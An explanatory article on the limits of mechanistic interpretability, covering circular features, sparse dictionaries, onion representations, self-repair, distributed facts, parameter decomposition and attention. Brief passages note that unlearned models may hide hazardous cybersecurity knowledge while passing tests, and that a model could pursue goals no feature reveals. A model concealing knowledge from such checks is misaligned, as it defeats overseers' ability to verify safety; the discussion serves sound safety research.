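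When the days of the week lie on a circle, a linear probe's score depends on what the probe has to predict, and a researcher couldn't infer the circle from the score alone. A probe for "Tuesday" can point at Tuesday's position on the circle. Its output is then 1 for Tuesday and 0.62 for the neighbouring days, so a threshold of 0.8 gives a perfect score. A probe for the day's number k explains only 66% of the variance, because Sunday and Monday are next to each other on the circle but six apart as numbers.

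A sparse dictionary represents the circle with a separate latent for each day. Latents can't be negative, so reconstructing the days from the two axes takes four latents (one for each end of u and v), usually with two active at once. Using seven latents, each pointing at one day, requires only one active at a time and so incurs a lower sparsity penalty. If the feature could also take values between the days, a single active latent would leave an error of up to sin(π/N), where N is the number of latents spaced around the circle. That is 0.43 for 7 latents and 0.04 for 70. Adding latents would therefore keep reducing the error, even though the feature has only two dimensions.

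Engels and colleagues used this tendency to search for such features, grouping latents with similar directions and examining what each group reconstructed together. A group counts as a multi-dimensional feature if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts never active together, like separate features for dog breeds. Real data rarely meets these conditions exactly, so they scored how closely each group met them. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days of the week, months of the year and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other groups they could interpret, and could not tell whether multi-dimensional features are rare or their method missed them.

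### What a circle is evidence of

To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as what day is two days from Monday.

| Model | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

GPT-2 has the circle but can't do the task, since guessing among the seven days would get about 7 of 49 right. In the other two models, Engels and colleagues located the circle in the activation at the word "Monday", moved that activation's point on the circle to another day's position, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

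These tests are good evidence that the model's calculation uses the day's position on the circle. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B computes an ordinary sum and then converts it to the answer, instead of rotating around the circle as small networks trained on clock arithmetic do. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers took the part of the activation that holds the sum from the prompt "6+8=" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the sum from a months question into an addition prompt, the model produced the ordinary sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March.

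Most of the addition happens in 28 MLP neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. These neurons write to circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than calendar cycles. At the position where the model computes its answer, the calendar circle appears only several layers after the addition. Someone who had found the calendar circle and shown that moving a point on it changes the answer could easily have described the algorithm incorrectly.

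Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* how the calendar circle could arise without a two-dimensional feature, even if the model doesn't calculate with it. They trained small autoencoders to compress 12 one-dimensional features, each correlated most with its neighbours in a ring. With fewer than 6 dimensions available, the network arranged the 12 directions in a circle, because correlated features can then help to reconstruct each other. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs instead, and with 12, each feature got its own perpendicular direction.

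The same thing happened with real text. January appears near February and December more often than near August, and an autoencoder that compressed lists of 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions put the months in a circle. The statistical test for multi-dimensional features can't rule out that a circle of months is 12 separate features compressed in this way. When each month has its own axis, the other 11 months are at zero on January's axis, so the months look like separate features. Once they are compressed into a circle, no straight line passes through more than two of them, so the same 12 features look like one two-dimensional feature.

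Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether the arrangement of the features matches how often they occur together. They also trained a network to predict the direction of one US city from another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map of the cities. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the map's two coordinates and replaced everything else with its average, and to 22% when they removed the coordinates. This network does represent continuous quantities, because the task requires them. The check is harder to apply to the days of the week in a language model, because the words are correlated and their order may also be useful to the model.

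A continuous feature should also have meaningful values between the named ones. Engels and colleagues reported a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and reached a different conclusion. Clock times shifted the day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

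Uncertainty between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, but mostly still in line with one of the days, so it didn't fill the gaps either. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the model's later activations changed in seven steps. These results fit Prieto and colleagues' explanation that the circle is a compact arrangement of separate features. But days are discrete, so the results may not extend to colours or temperatures. Part of the stepped pattern also comes from the output scores for the day names.

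### A curve with values in between

Character counts are a clearer case of a curved feature that a model uses. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, for which it has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high probe score does not show that the feature is a single direction.

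Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension wouldn't be enough. Along a single direction, 150 values spaced far enough apart to withstand noise would need activations of very different lengths, which transformers handle badly because they rescale activations before each layer. The model also has to compare the count with the line width, and an attention head makes such comparisons with a dot product. If both quantities were single numbers, the dot product would multiply them, and the result would keep growing without marking the point where they match. With curves, the head can rotate one against the other so that the dot product peaks when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the line of text is about to end.

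In a test of this account, replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The probe therefore predicts the count accurately, but its single direction is misleading about how the model represents the count. Deleting that direction would probably leave much of the information about the count in place.

The dictionary gave a different partial view, with ten latents that each respond to a range of counts. Two or three are active at a time, and together they reconstruct the curve well. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax" because one variable becomes many latents, with even more interactions between them. Describing the curve directly avoids this problem, but it requires already knowing which variable to look for.

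### How dictionaries cover curves

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured how well five SAE designs represent manifolds (roughly, smooth curves or surfaces) on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In the best outcome, which they call capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the curve's subspace and is active for all its values. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, with almost no overlap. Dilution is a mixture in which many latents overlap and no small group is enough.

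All the SAEs analysed explained more than 85% of the variance in activations, so poor reconstruction was not the issue. For features such as colour, temperature and year, latents were added one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved reconstruction. On average across the SAE designs, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the feature's number of dimensions, a pattern called dilution. For the year feature, most of the SAEs had some latents that respond to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that respond to the decade.

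An SAE can in principle capture a feature that is not a single direction. On synthetic data made from 48 known shapes, an SAE came closest to doing so when about four latents could be active at once. It broke the shapes into pieces when fewer could be active, and spread them across too many latents when more could. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, and different features may well need different numbers.

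A researcher who reads such latents one by one will see several detectors for particular dates and may miss that they describe a single quantity. Bhalla and colleagues add that pushing an activation along one latent's direction takes it off the curve, which may be why attempts to control models with single latents are often unreliable. They also tried to regroup the latents by feature afterwards. Similarity of direction, the measure Engels and colleagues had used, did not separate the latents of three test features. Statistics on which latents are active together, or exclude each other, did much better. The test was small, with three latents per feature, and Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of regrouping a workaround.

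### When no linear readout works

The features described so far lie in flat subspaces, which linear methods can at least find. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a network for which this isn't true. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores its memory in a single vector. The task was to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens, and networks with only 48 and 64 hidden units got 95% and 97% of the sequences exactly right, respectively.

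Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence. Swapping these subspaces between two inputs should have swapped the corresponding tokens, but this never worked in the two smallest networks. Subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens worked 1% of the time. These networks instead store position as magnitude. They multiply each token's vector by a factor that depends on the token's position, then add the results. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because reading one layer requires peeling off the larger ones first. Similarly, the decimal number 352 stores three digits in a single number. No fixed multiplier extracts the middle digit from every three-digit number, but subtracting 300 from 352 makes the 5 easy to read.

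Adding the difference between the new and old token vectors, scaled for that position, successfully replaced a token 83% of the time with 48 units and 87% with 64. Networks with 512 or more units did have a linear subspace for each position, so networks may learn the onion representation when they are very short of space. This evidence comes from tiny networks on an artificial task, and transformers may never learn such a representation.

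Csordás and colleagues intended their result as a counterexample to a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. They follow Smith (2024), who distinguishes a weak form, in which networks encode some concepts as directions, from a strong form, in which networks encode all concepts this way. The strong feature hypothesis also assumes that people can understand the meaning of each direction by itself. If so, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model, and one could check the model's safety by going through the list.

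There are good reasons to doubt the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis even if onion representations never occur in large models. Finding many interpretable directions supports only the weak form. It is also unclear what a complete list of features would contain, since "dog" can be one concept or hundreds of breeds. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, a large dictionary might give each of the nine combinations its own latent and hide the simpler scheme. Some directions might hold working variables, such as a counter for how often a step has been repeated, which make sense only to someone who knows the procedure.

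The most fundamental objection to relying on features is that a system can act on knowledge that none of them represents. A chess program may prefer a move because a search through thousands of positions favoured it. One can find the number that records the preference, but no feature represents the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. A model could similarly pursue a goal through many separate habits, without any "goal" feature. This argument shows only that such a model is possible, not how much of a real language model works this way. Looking for features is still useful for catching particular problems, but finding no harmful ones doesn't establish that a model is safe.

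### The cost of allowing any map

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is dangerous to let interpretability methods use nonlinear maps, which is the obvious response to onions. The paper examines a common way of testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers learn a map that translates activations into new coordinates, with some reserved for each of the algorithm's variables. They replace one variable's coordinates with those from another input, translate back, and run the rest of the network. The score is how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most studies allow only linear maps, usually rotations.

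Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between essentially any network and any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that, at each layer, every possible output has some activation that produces it. Roughly, the map can then recover the network's input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and convert the result into an activation that produces the required output. A perfect match can therefore come from computation in the map rather than in the network.

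This also happens in practice. In one standard task, a model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Sutter and colleagues used a flexible enough map to get a perfect score for the usual algorithm on untrained language models with random weights.

Linear maps avoid this result, but they would have missed the onion representations. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. The onion result is more convincing than the theorem might suggest, because its map is restricted to a vector for each token and a simple rule for scaling that vector by position. Researchers can check such a result by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network. If the score is just as high there, it is not evidence about what training produced. The complexity of the map may also be informative. In the language models that Sutter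 and colleagues tested, progressively simpler maps could achieve a perfect score as training went on.

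## What goes wrong when a computation is spread over many parts?

Researchers often test an explanation of a network one part at a time, by removing a single attention head, reading a single layer, or listing the neurons with the largest effects. These tests can fail when a network spreads a computation over many parts, even if every feature has a clean direction. The table lists four ways they fail.

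| Form of spreading | Test it defeats | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant parts | Removing one part at a time | Another part takes over |
| Many small contributions | Keeping only the parts with large effects | No single part has a large effect |
| Features built across layers | Describing one layer by itself | The layer holds an unfinished or temporary version |
| Narrow heuristics in place of one algorithm | Comparing answers with those of a proposed algorithm | Both give the same answers on most inputs |

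### When removing a part changes nothing

A behaviour can survive the ablation of a part that normally contributes to it, because another part can compensate. For example, two attention heads, A and B, might each be able to supply the right answer. A normally adds 4 to the answer's logit. B adds 4 if the answer is missing from the residual stream and nothing if it is already there. Ablating A makes B add 4 instead, so the logit stays the same.

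| Removed | A adds | B adds | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | – | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | – | 4 |
| A and B | – | – | 0 |

Suppose head A adds 4 to the logit of the model's answer, and head B adds nothing unless A is removed, in which case B replaces A's contribution. Removing either head alone has no effect, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Measuring each head's direct effect, meaning what it adds to the answer's logit, gives 4 for A and 0 for B. This correctly describes the normal run but misses B's ability to replace A. Removing heads in pairs would reveal that ability, but a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs, and if a third head could also replace A, removing any two of the three would have no effect.

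*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "overdetermination" for cases where several pathways are each sufficient for a behaviour. It argues that this is a deeper problem than statistical noise because incompatible explanations can then fit equally well. In the paper's example, pathways A and B are each sufficient, so a circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does one containing only B.

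Researchers first saw this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small. In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced how the model completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John at the store, and found that a few heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed those heads, others that had contributed little began copying the name, and the model's preference for it fell only slightly. They called the replacements backup heads and suspected that these heads came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

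McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. The compensation was strongest when the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

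Some of this compensation came from late MLPs rather than from backups like head B. These MLPs push down the logit of the leading answer, and push less when the attention layer promoting that answer is removed. Suppose A adds 4 and a later MLP subtracts half of whatever A added. The answer then leads by 2, and removing A reduces the lead to 0. Because A's direct effect is 4 but the lead falls by only 2, half the damage seems to have been repaired, even though nothing else in the network can produce the answer. At layer 23 of the 32 in the DeepMind model, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs of this kind.

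Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many later heads in several model families showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Removing a head with a positive direct effect sometimes even improved the model's prediction. A fixed correction, such as assuming 70% of every effect is repaired, would therefore not work.

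Some self-repair doesn't require any other head or MLP to respond. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything else counts for more. For a head with no layers after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

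Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired, though only the scale has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. Interpretability researchers often ignore the rescaling or treat it as linear.

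A small ablation effect can therefore mean that a part is unimportant, that it has a backup, that another part was counteracting it, or that the rescaling compensated for its removal. Holding the later parts fixed during the ablation helps to separate these cases, but it doesn't settle which parts to credit for the behaviour when several could have produced it.

Nobody has established why networks compensate for ablated components. A model never loses a layer in normal use, so backup components seem to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components and so favors networks that work without them. Rushing and Nanda offer a different explanation, which they call speculative, based on the iterative inference hypothesis that successive layers gradually refine the prediction. A later layer would then partly correct an ablation just as it corrects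 other errors.

### Facts in many small pieces

Interpretability methods can miss small contributions even when the rest of the network doesn't compensate for a removed part. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.05 to the lead of the right answer, and the rest of the network subtracts 3. The lead is 5 − 3 = 2. Removing one neuron reduces it to 1.95, which doesn't change the answer, and the lead only reaches zero once 40 neurons are gone. A method that discards every contribution below 0.1 would discard all 100.

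Removing parts as a group can distinguish this case from redundancy. When contributions are additive, the effect of removing the group equals the sum of the effects of removing each part alone. For the redundant heads A and B, the single effects sum to 0, but the joint effect is 4.

Factual recall became the standard example of distributed computation. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how an open model with 2.8 billion parameters recalls which sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup to a few early MLP layers but did not find a satisfying explanation of how the neurons in those layers perform it. Many people took this as a sign that neurons were the wrong unit for understanding factual recall.

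Shone and Dunlap have since given evidence that a fact can be distributed over many neurons and still be readable. They confirm that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But they also find that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and that the fact reaches the output by several paths a person can follow.

This doesn't fully answer the question Nanda and colleagues asked. Knowing that a set of neurons contributes concepts related to baseball doesn't explain how the weights make those neurons fire for one athlete's name and not another's. Recognising a related concept is easier than predicting from a model's weights which facts it has stored, and only the prediction would show that someone understands the lookup.

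Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but if a fact has several routes to the output, blocking the usual one may leave the knowledge in place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity questions. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. A model with hidden knowledge could still pass a test that only checks for wrong answers.

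### Features that take several layers

A residual stream carries information forward, so an SAE trained separately at each layer may find the same feature again and again. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses one set of latents for several layers. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at those layers, it computes

z = σ(U₁h₁ + U₂h₂ + … + b)

ĥₗ = Dₗz + cₗ  (for each layer l)

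Each latent has one activation but a separate direction at every layer. Many latents in the experiments had substantial strength over a range of layers, usually peaking at one layer and declining on either side. This is evidence that much of what a dictionary finds at a single layer is part of something that spans several layers.

A crosscoder latent whose direction differs between layers may not be a single feature that changes direction, because a crosscoder can combine directions that tend to be active on the same inputs. For example, if one layer detects a city and a later layer uses that to retrieve its country, a single latent might cover both, even though they are separate steps in the network's computation.

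Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether a direction's meaning changes with depth. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and they found that this vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is evidence against each layer having its own code. But the direction that represents a feature could still change if later layers add new vectors and remove old ones.

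Layers remove a good deal of what earlier layers write. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare the total vectors that different layers add to the stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no opposition on average.

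The models learn this behaviour. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. In Llama 3.1 8B, corrections were most frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context. A newline had about 12 corrections on average, compared with about 8 for "sustainability".

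Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. The measurements show that layers partly cancel each other, but don't establish that the cancelled part consists of unsuitable candidates. Either way, a dictionary trained on one layer's output will describe some content that the next layer cancels. A probe on that output could accurately detect a property just before the network removes much of it.

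This correction may also explain some self-repair. If a layer normally cancels part of what the previous layer wrote, removing the previous layer also removes the need for the cancellation. But this can't explain the original backup heads, which were found in GPT-2, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or in one other model family.

### Arithmetic without one procedure

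A network may also have no single algorithm to find. Nikankin and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found MLP neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the logits of answers that fit it. For 47 + 85, one neuron might promote every answer between 125 and 140, while another promotes every answer ending in 2. The only answer both promote is 132, although neither neuron has added the two numbers.

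A researcher who proposed that the model adds digit by digit and carries the one would predict the right answer here. The proposal could pass thousands of such checks, since every correct method of addition gives the same results. The model's errors are more useful for telling the two accounts apart. Under the heuristic account, if the range neuron responds wrongly to some pair of numbers, the model should give a particular kind of wrong answer that carrying would not produce. Removing a neuron should also impair the model on problems that match the neuron's pattern, but not on most others.

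Whether a collection of neurons counts as heuristics or an algorithm also depends on how one describes it. The addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found write to circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Each neuron could seem to follow a separate rule about last digits or even numbers, but the whole group has a shorter description as a calculation on several circles. Other collections that look like unrelated rules may also have a shorter description that no one has found yet, though this isn't guaranteed.

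### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

The methods described so far mostly start from architectural units, such as heads and layers, or from directions in activations. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights into components. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any input, and each should be as simple as possible.

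Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads one direction of the input, v, and writes one direction of the output, u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can work on overlapping features. Δ is whatever the pieces don't reproduce, and training keeps it small. A second network estimates, from 0 to 1, how necessary each piece is at each token position. Training rewards low estimates, but also requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unnecessary pieces is wholly or partly removed.

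There are too many combinations to check them all, so the 2025 method tried random ones, which can easily miss redundancy. Suppose any one of ten pieces can carry a behaviour on its own, and each piece is scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1. All ten factors fall below 0.1 only once in ten billion draws on average. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination that does the most damage. If their method had marked both A and B as unnecessary in the example above, the search would remove both and expose the mistake.

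The search can mark either A or B alone as necessary, though. Either choice passes the test because each works without the other. The method protects against missing a redundant computation altogether, but it can give one of several equally good accounts.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In attention layers, which sparse dictionaries have generally handled poorly, they found interpretable pieces that span several heads. They also used the pieces to edit how the model predicts emoticons. According to a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the damaging combinations seemed important for finding the parts that matter on a prompt, and this casts doubt on subnetworks found by other methods.

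As of May 2026, this was the first full language model to be decomposed in this way. Earlier work had decomposed only a single layer of GPT-2 small. The model is less than a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B, so the results don't show that the approach works at the scale of models people use. The approach also assumes that a network uses different parts of itself on different inputs. If a computation needs nearly all the weights on every input, it has no small set of pieces for the approach to find.

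### Computation with no short description

An explanation should be shorter than the thing it explains, and formal proofs offer a way to measure this. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. Such a bound can always be proved by running the model on every input, which takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. A shorter proof has to use some fact about how the model works. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and that more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds.

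The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure added up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 terms, each either +0.05 or −0.05. If the signs are independent, the terms mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.5. A proof that doesn't check the signs must allow for the worst case of 5. Checking every sign would tighten the bound but lengthen the proof.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, looks for explanations that needn't be proofs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes to measure them in bits of surprise. Checking whether a weight is positive, for example, counts as one bit. The total also includes any surprise about the model's accuracy that remains after the explanation. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits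 of optimisation that training used to select the model.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies this standard to networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The best-studied ones take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. The smallest of these has 10 parameters and is wrong on about one list in 13,000. Its output is a linear function of the two inputs within each of a few regions, so ARC could check the regions directly. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, comparisons in four regions for 4, and a very precise match in the other two for about 22. The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation.

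Checking every region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. ARC believes it more or less understands the next network, which has 32 parameters, after using approximate symmetries to shorten the analysis. It hasn't reached that level of understanding for a network with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy.

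ARC partly explained the larger network. Two of its 16 neurons together keep track of the largest number so far. A third calculates how far the latest number falls below that maximum, and two others do the same but leave one recent number out of the maximum. Most of the remaining 11 have dense connections that don't separate into parts like these. ARC used ideas from the neurons it understood to build a 22-neuron network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But most neurons in the trained network have no known counterpart in the hand-built one, so building a better network did not explain how the trained one solves the task.

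ARC also tests an explanation by using it to estimate a model's accuracy from its weights, then comparing that estimate with one from running the model on random inputs for the same amount of computation. It would regard matching random sampling on the 432-parameter network as a major research breakthrough. Someone could learn useful things about the network without meeting this standard. But language models can easily do the same task, so it is hard to see how anyone could fully explain a language model without first being able to explain networks like this one.

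The network may have a short explanation that ARC hasn't found, but it's also possible that none exists. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there aren't enough shorter strings to describe them all. Trained weights are far from random, but nothing in the usual training objective rewards them for being easy to describe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* accepts that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. ARC therefore wants to develop algorithms that can use such an explanation to predict the network's behaviour without anyone having to read it.

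## Why do explanations leave out how attention chooses where to look?

An explanation can also omit a computation because the method excludes it in advance. Attribution graphs take each attention head's choice of where to read as given. They can show what information a head moved, but not why it read from one token rather than another. On some prompts, that choice is most of the computation.

### Where a head reads and what it moves

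An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream x at each token position, called the query, the key and the value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ    kⱼ = W_K xⱼ    vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

To decide where position i reads from, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key at every position j up to and including i:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_head

Here d_head is the length of these vectors, often 64 or 128. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and these weights are the attention pattern:

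Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The head averages the values with these weights and writes the result to the stream:

outputᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Queries and keys affect only the attention weights, through the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. Values affect only what the head moves, through W_OV = W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues (2021) named these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. A head can attend to a token because of one property and copy a different one. For example, it can attend to a name because it follows "Aunt" and copy the name itself. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) assumes in its descriptions of heads that the same features matter in both circuits, but acknowledges that they may not.

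### What a frozen pattern hides

If the weights Aᵢⱼ are constants, the head's output is a linear function of the stream, so doubling a feature at position j doubles what the head carries from there to position i. This is why attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does the same in an image-generating transformer, where freezing turns each attention block into a linear map plus a constant.

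For example, when asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The original attribution graph had a direct edge from the token "B" in the question to the output "B". That edge is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model picked B rather than A or C.

In a simplified version, one head reads from the three option letters. A "correct answer" feature adds 3 to an option's attention score, the other scores are 0, and each letter adds 10 times its attention weight to its own logit. Suppose the feature then moves from B to A.

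| | Original run | Feature moved to A, attention recomputed | Feature moved to A, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on A, B, C | 0.045, 0.91, 0.045 | 0.91, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.045, 0.91, 0.045 |
| Logits of A, B, C | 0.45, 9.1, 0.45 | 9.1, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 9.1, 0.45 |
| Answer | B | A | B |

The feature determines the answer, but it has no effect when attention is frozen, so a graph would give it no edge through this head. The graph still describes the original run exactly, but it is wrong about what would happen if the model represented something else, which is usually what people want an explanation for.

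Replacing the frozen weights with the slope of the softmax would help only with small changes. In the example, the slope predicts that removing the feature from B lowers B's weight by 0.25, but the weight actually falls by 0.58, from 0.91 to 0.33.

### Pairs of features and competing positions

The obvious repair is to explain the scores in terms of features as well. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) states the assumption behind this, that a head attends to a token because particular pairs of features are present, one at each position. If the stream at the query position is a sum of features fₐwₐ, and at the key position a sum of features g_b u_b, the score is

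s = Σₐ Σ_b fₐ g_b (wₐᵀ W_QK u_b) / √d_head

Every feature on the query side interacts with every feature on the key side. For one head and one pair of tokens, 50 active features on each side give 50 × 50 = 2,500 terms. Including a bias and an error term on each side raises the number to 52 × 52 = 2,704. For a query that can read from 1,000 positions, the same head has about 2.7 million terms.

Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position in the text. The same two features can then raise the score when the tokens are close together and lower it when they are far apart.

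A full list of terms would explain a token's score but not its weight, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. In the example above, B has a score of 3 and a weight of 0.91. If another token appears with a score of 4, B's weight falls to 0.26, although B itself is unchanged. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the weights the same. Only terms that differ between positions affect the weights, so a feature pair could be the largest term in B's score and have no influence on the choice of B if it contributes equally at every position.

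Competition for attention can also produce conditional behavior. In *HeadVis*, an Anthropic paper about a tool for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out that a head can implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A a higher score than B. They don't know how common this is, because they have studied only one pair of tokens at a time.

### When the head is the wrong unit

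Another difficulty is that one behaviour may involve several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found an example when they decomposed the weights of their small language model. One head in layer 1 looks like a textbook "previous token head", with around 60% of its attention on the token just before. But the pieces responsible for this, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, extend over most heads in the layer. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

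The heads mostly read different information from the previous token, so they weren't simply duplicates. Sharing the behaviour may let the layer move more information than a single head could. Someone who studied only the textbook head would describe it correctly but miss most of what the layer does with recent tokens.

A simple attribution can also miss a limit on when a head attends. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, it also links the pieces of long words and the two halves of a year such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776". The attributions for years paired "1" with the three digits after it. But when the researchers tried every year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown any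 sign of that limit.

Some researchers call such mixing attention superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons. According to Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues in *Progress on Attention*, Anthropic's team made it a research priority partly because of a toy model. The analogy is imperfect because a head can write unrelated results along different directions, which a later layer can separate without help from other heads. An MLP neuron writes along one direction, so a later layer needs other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

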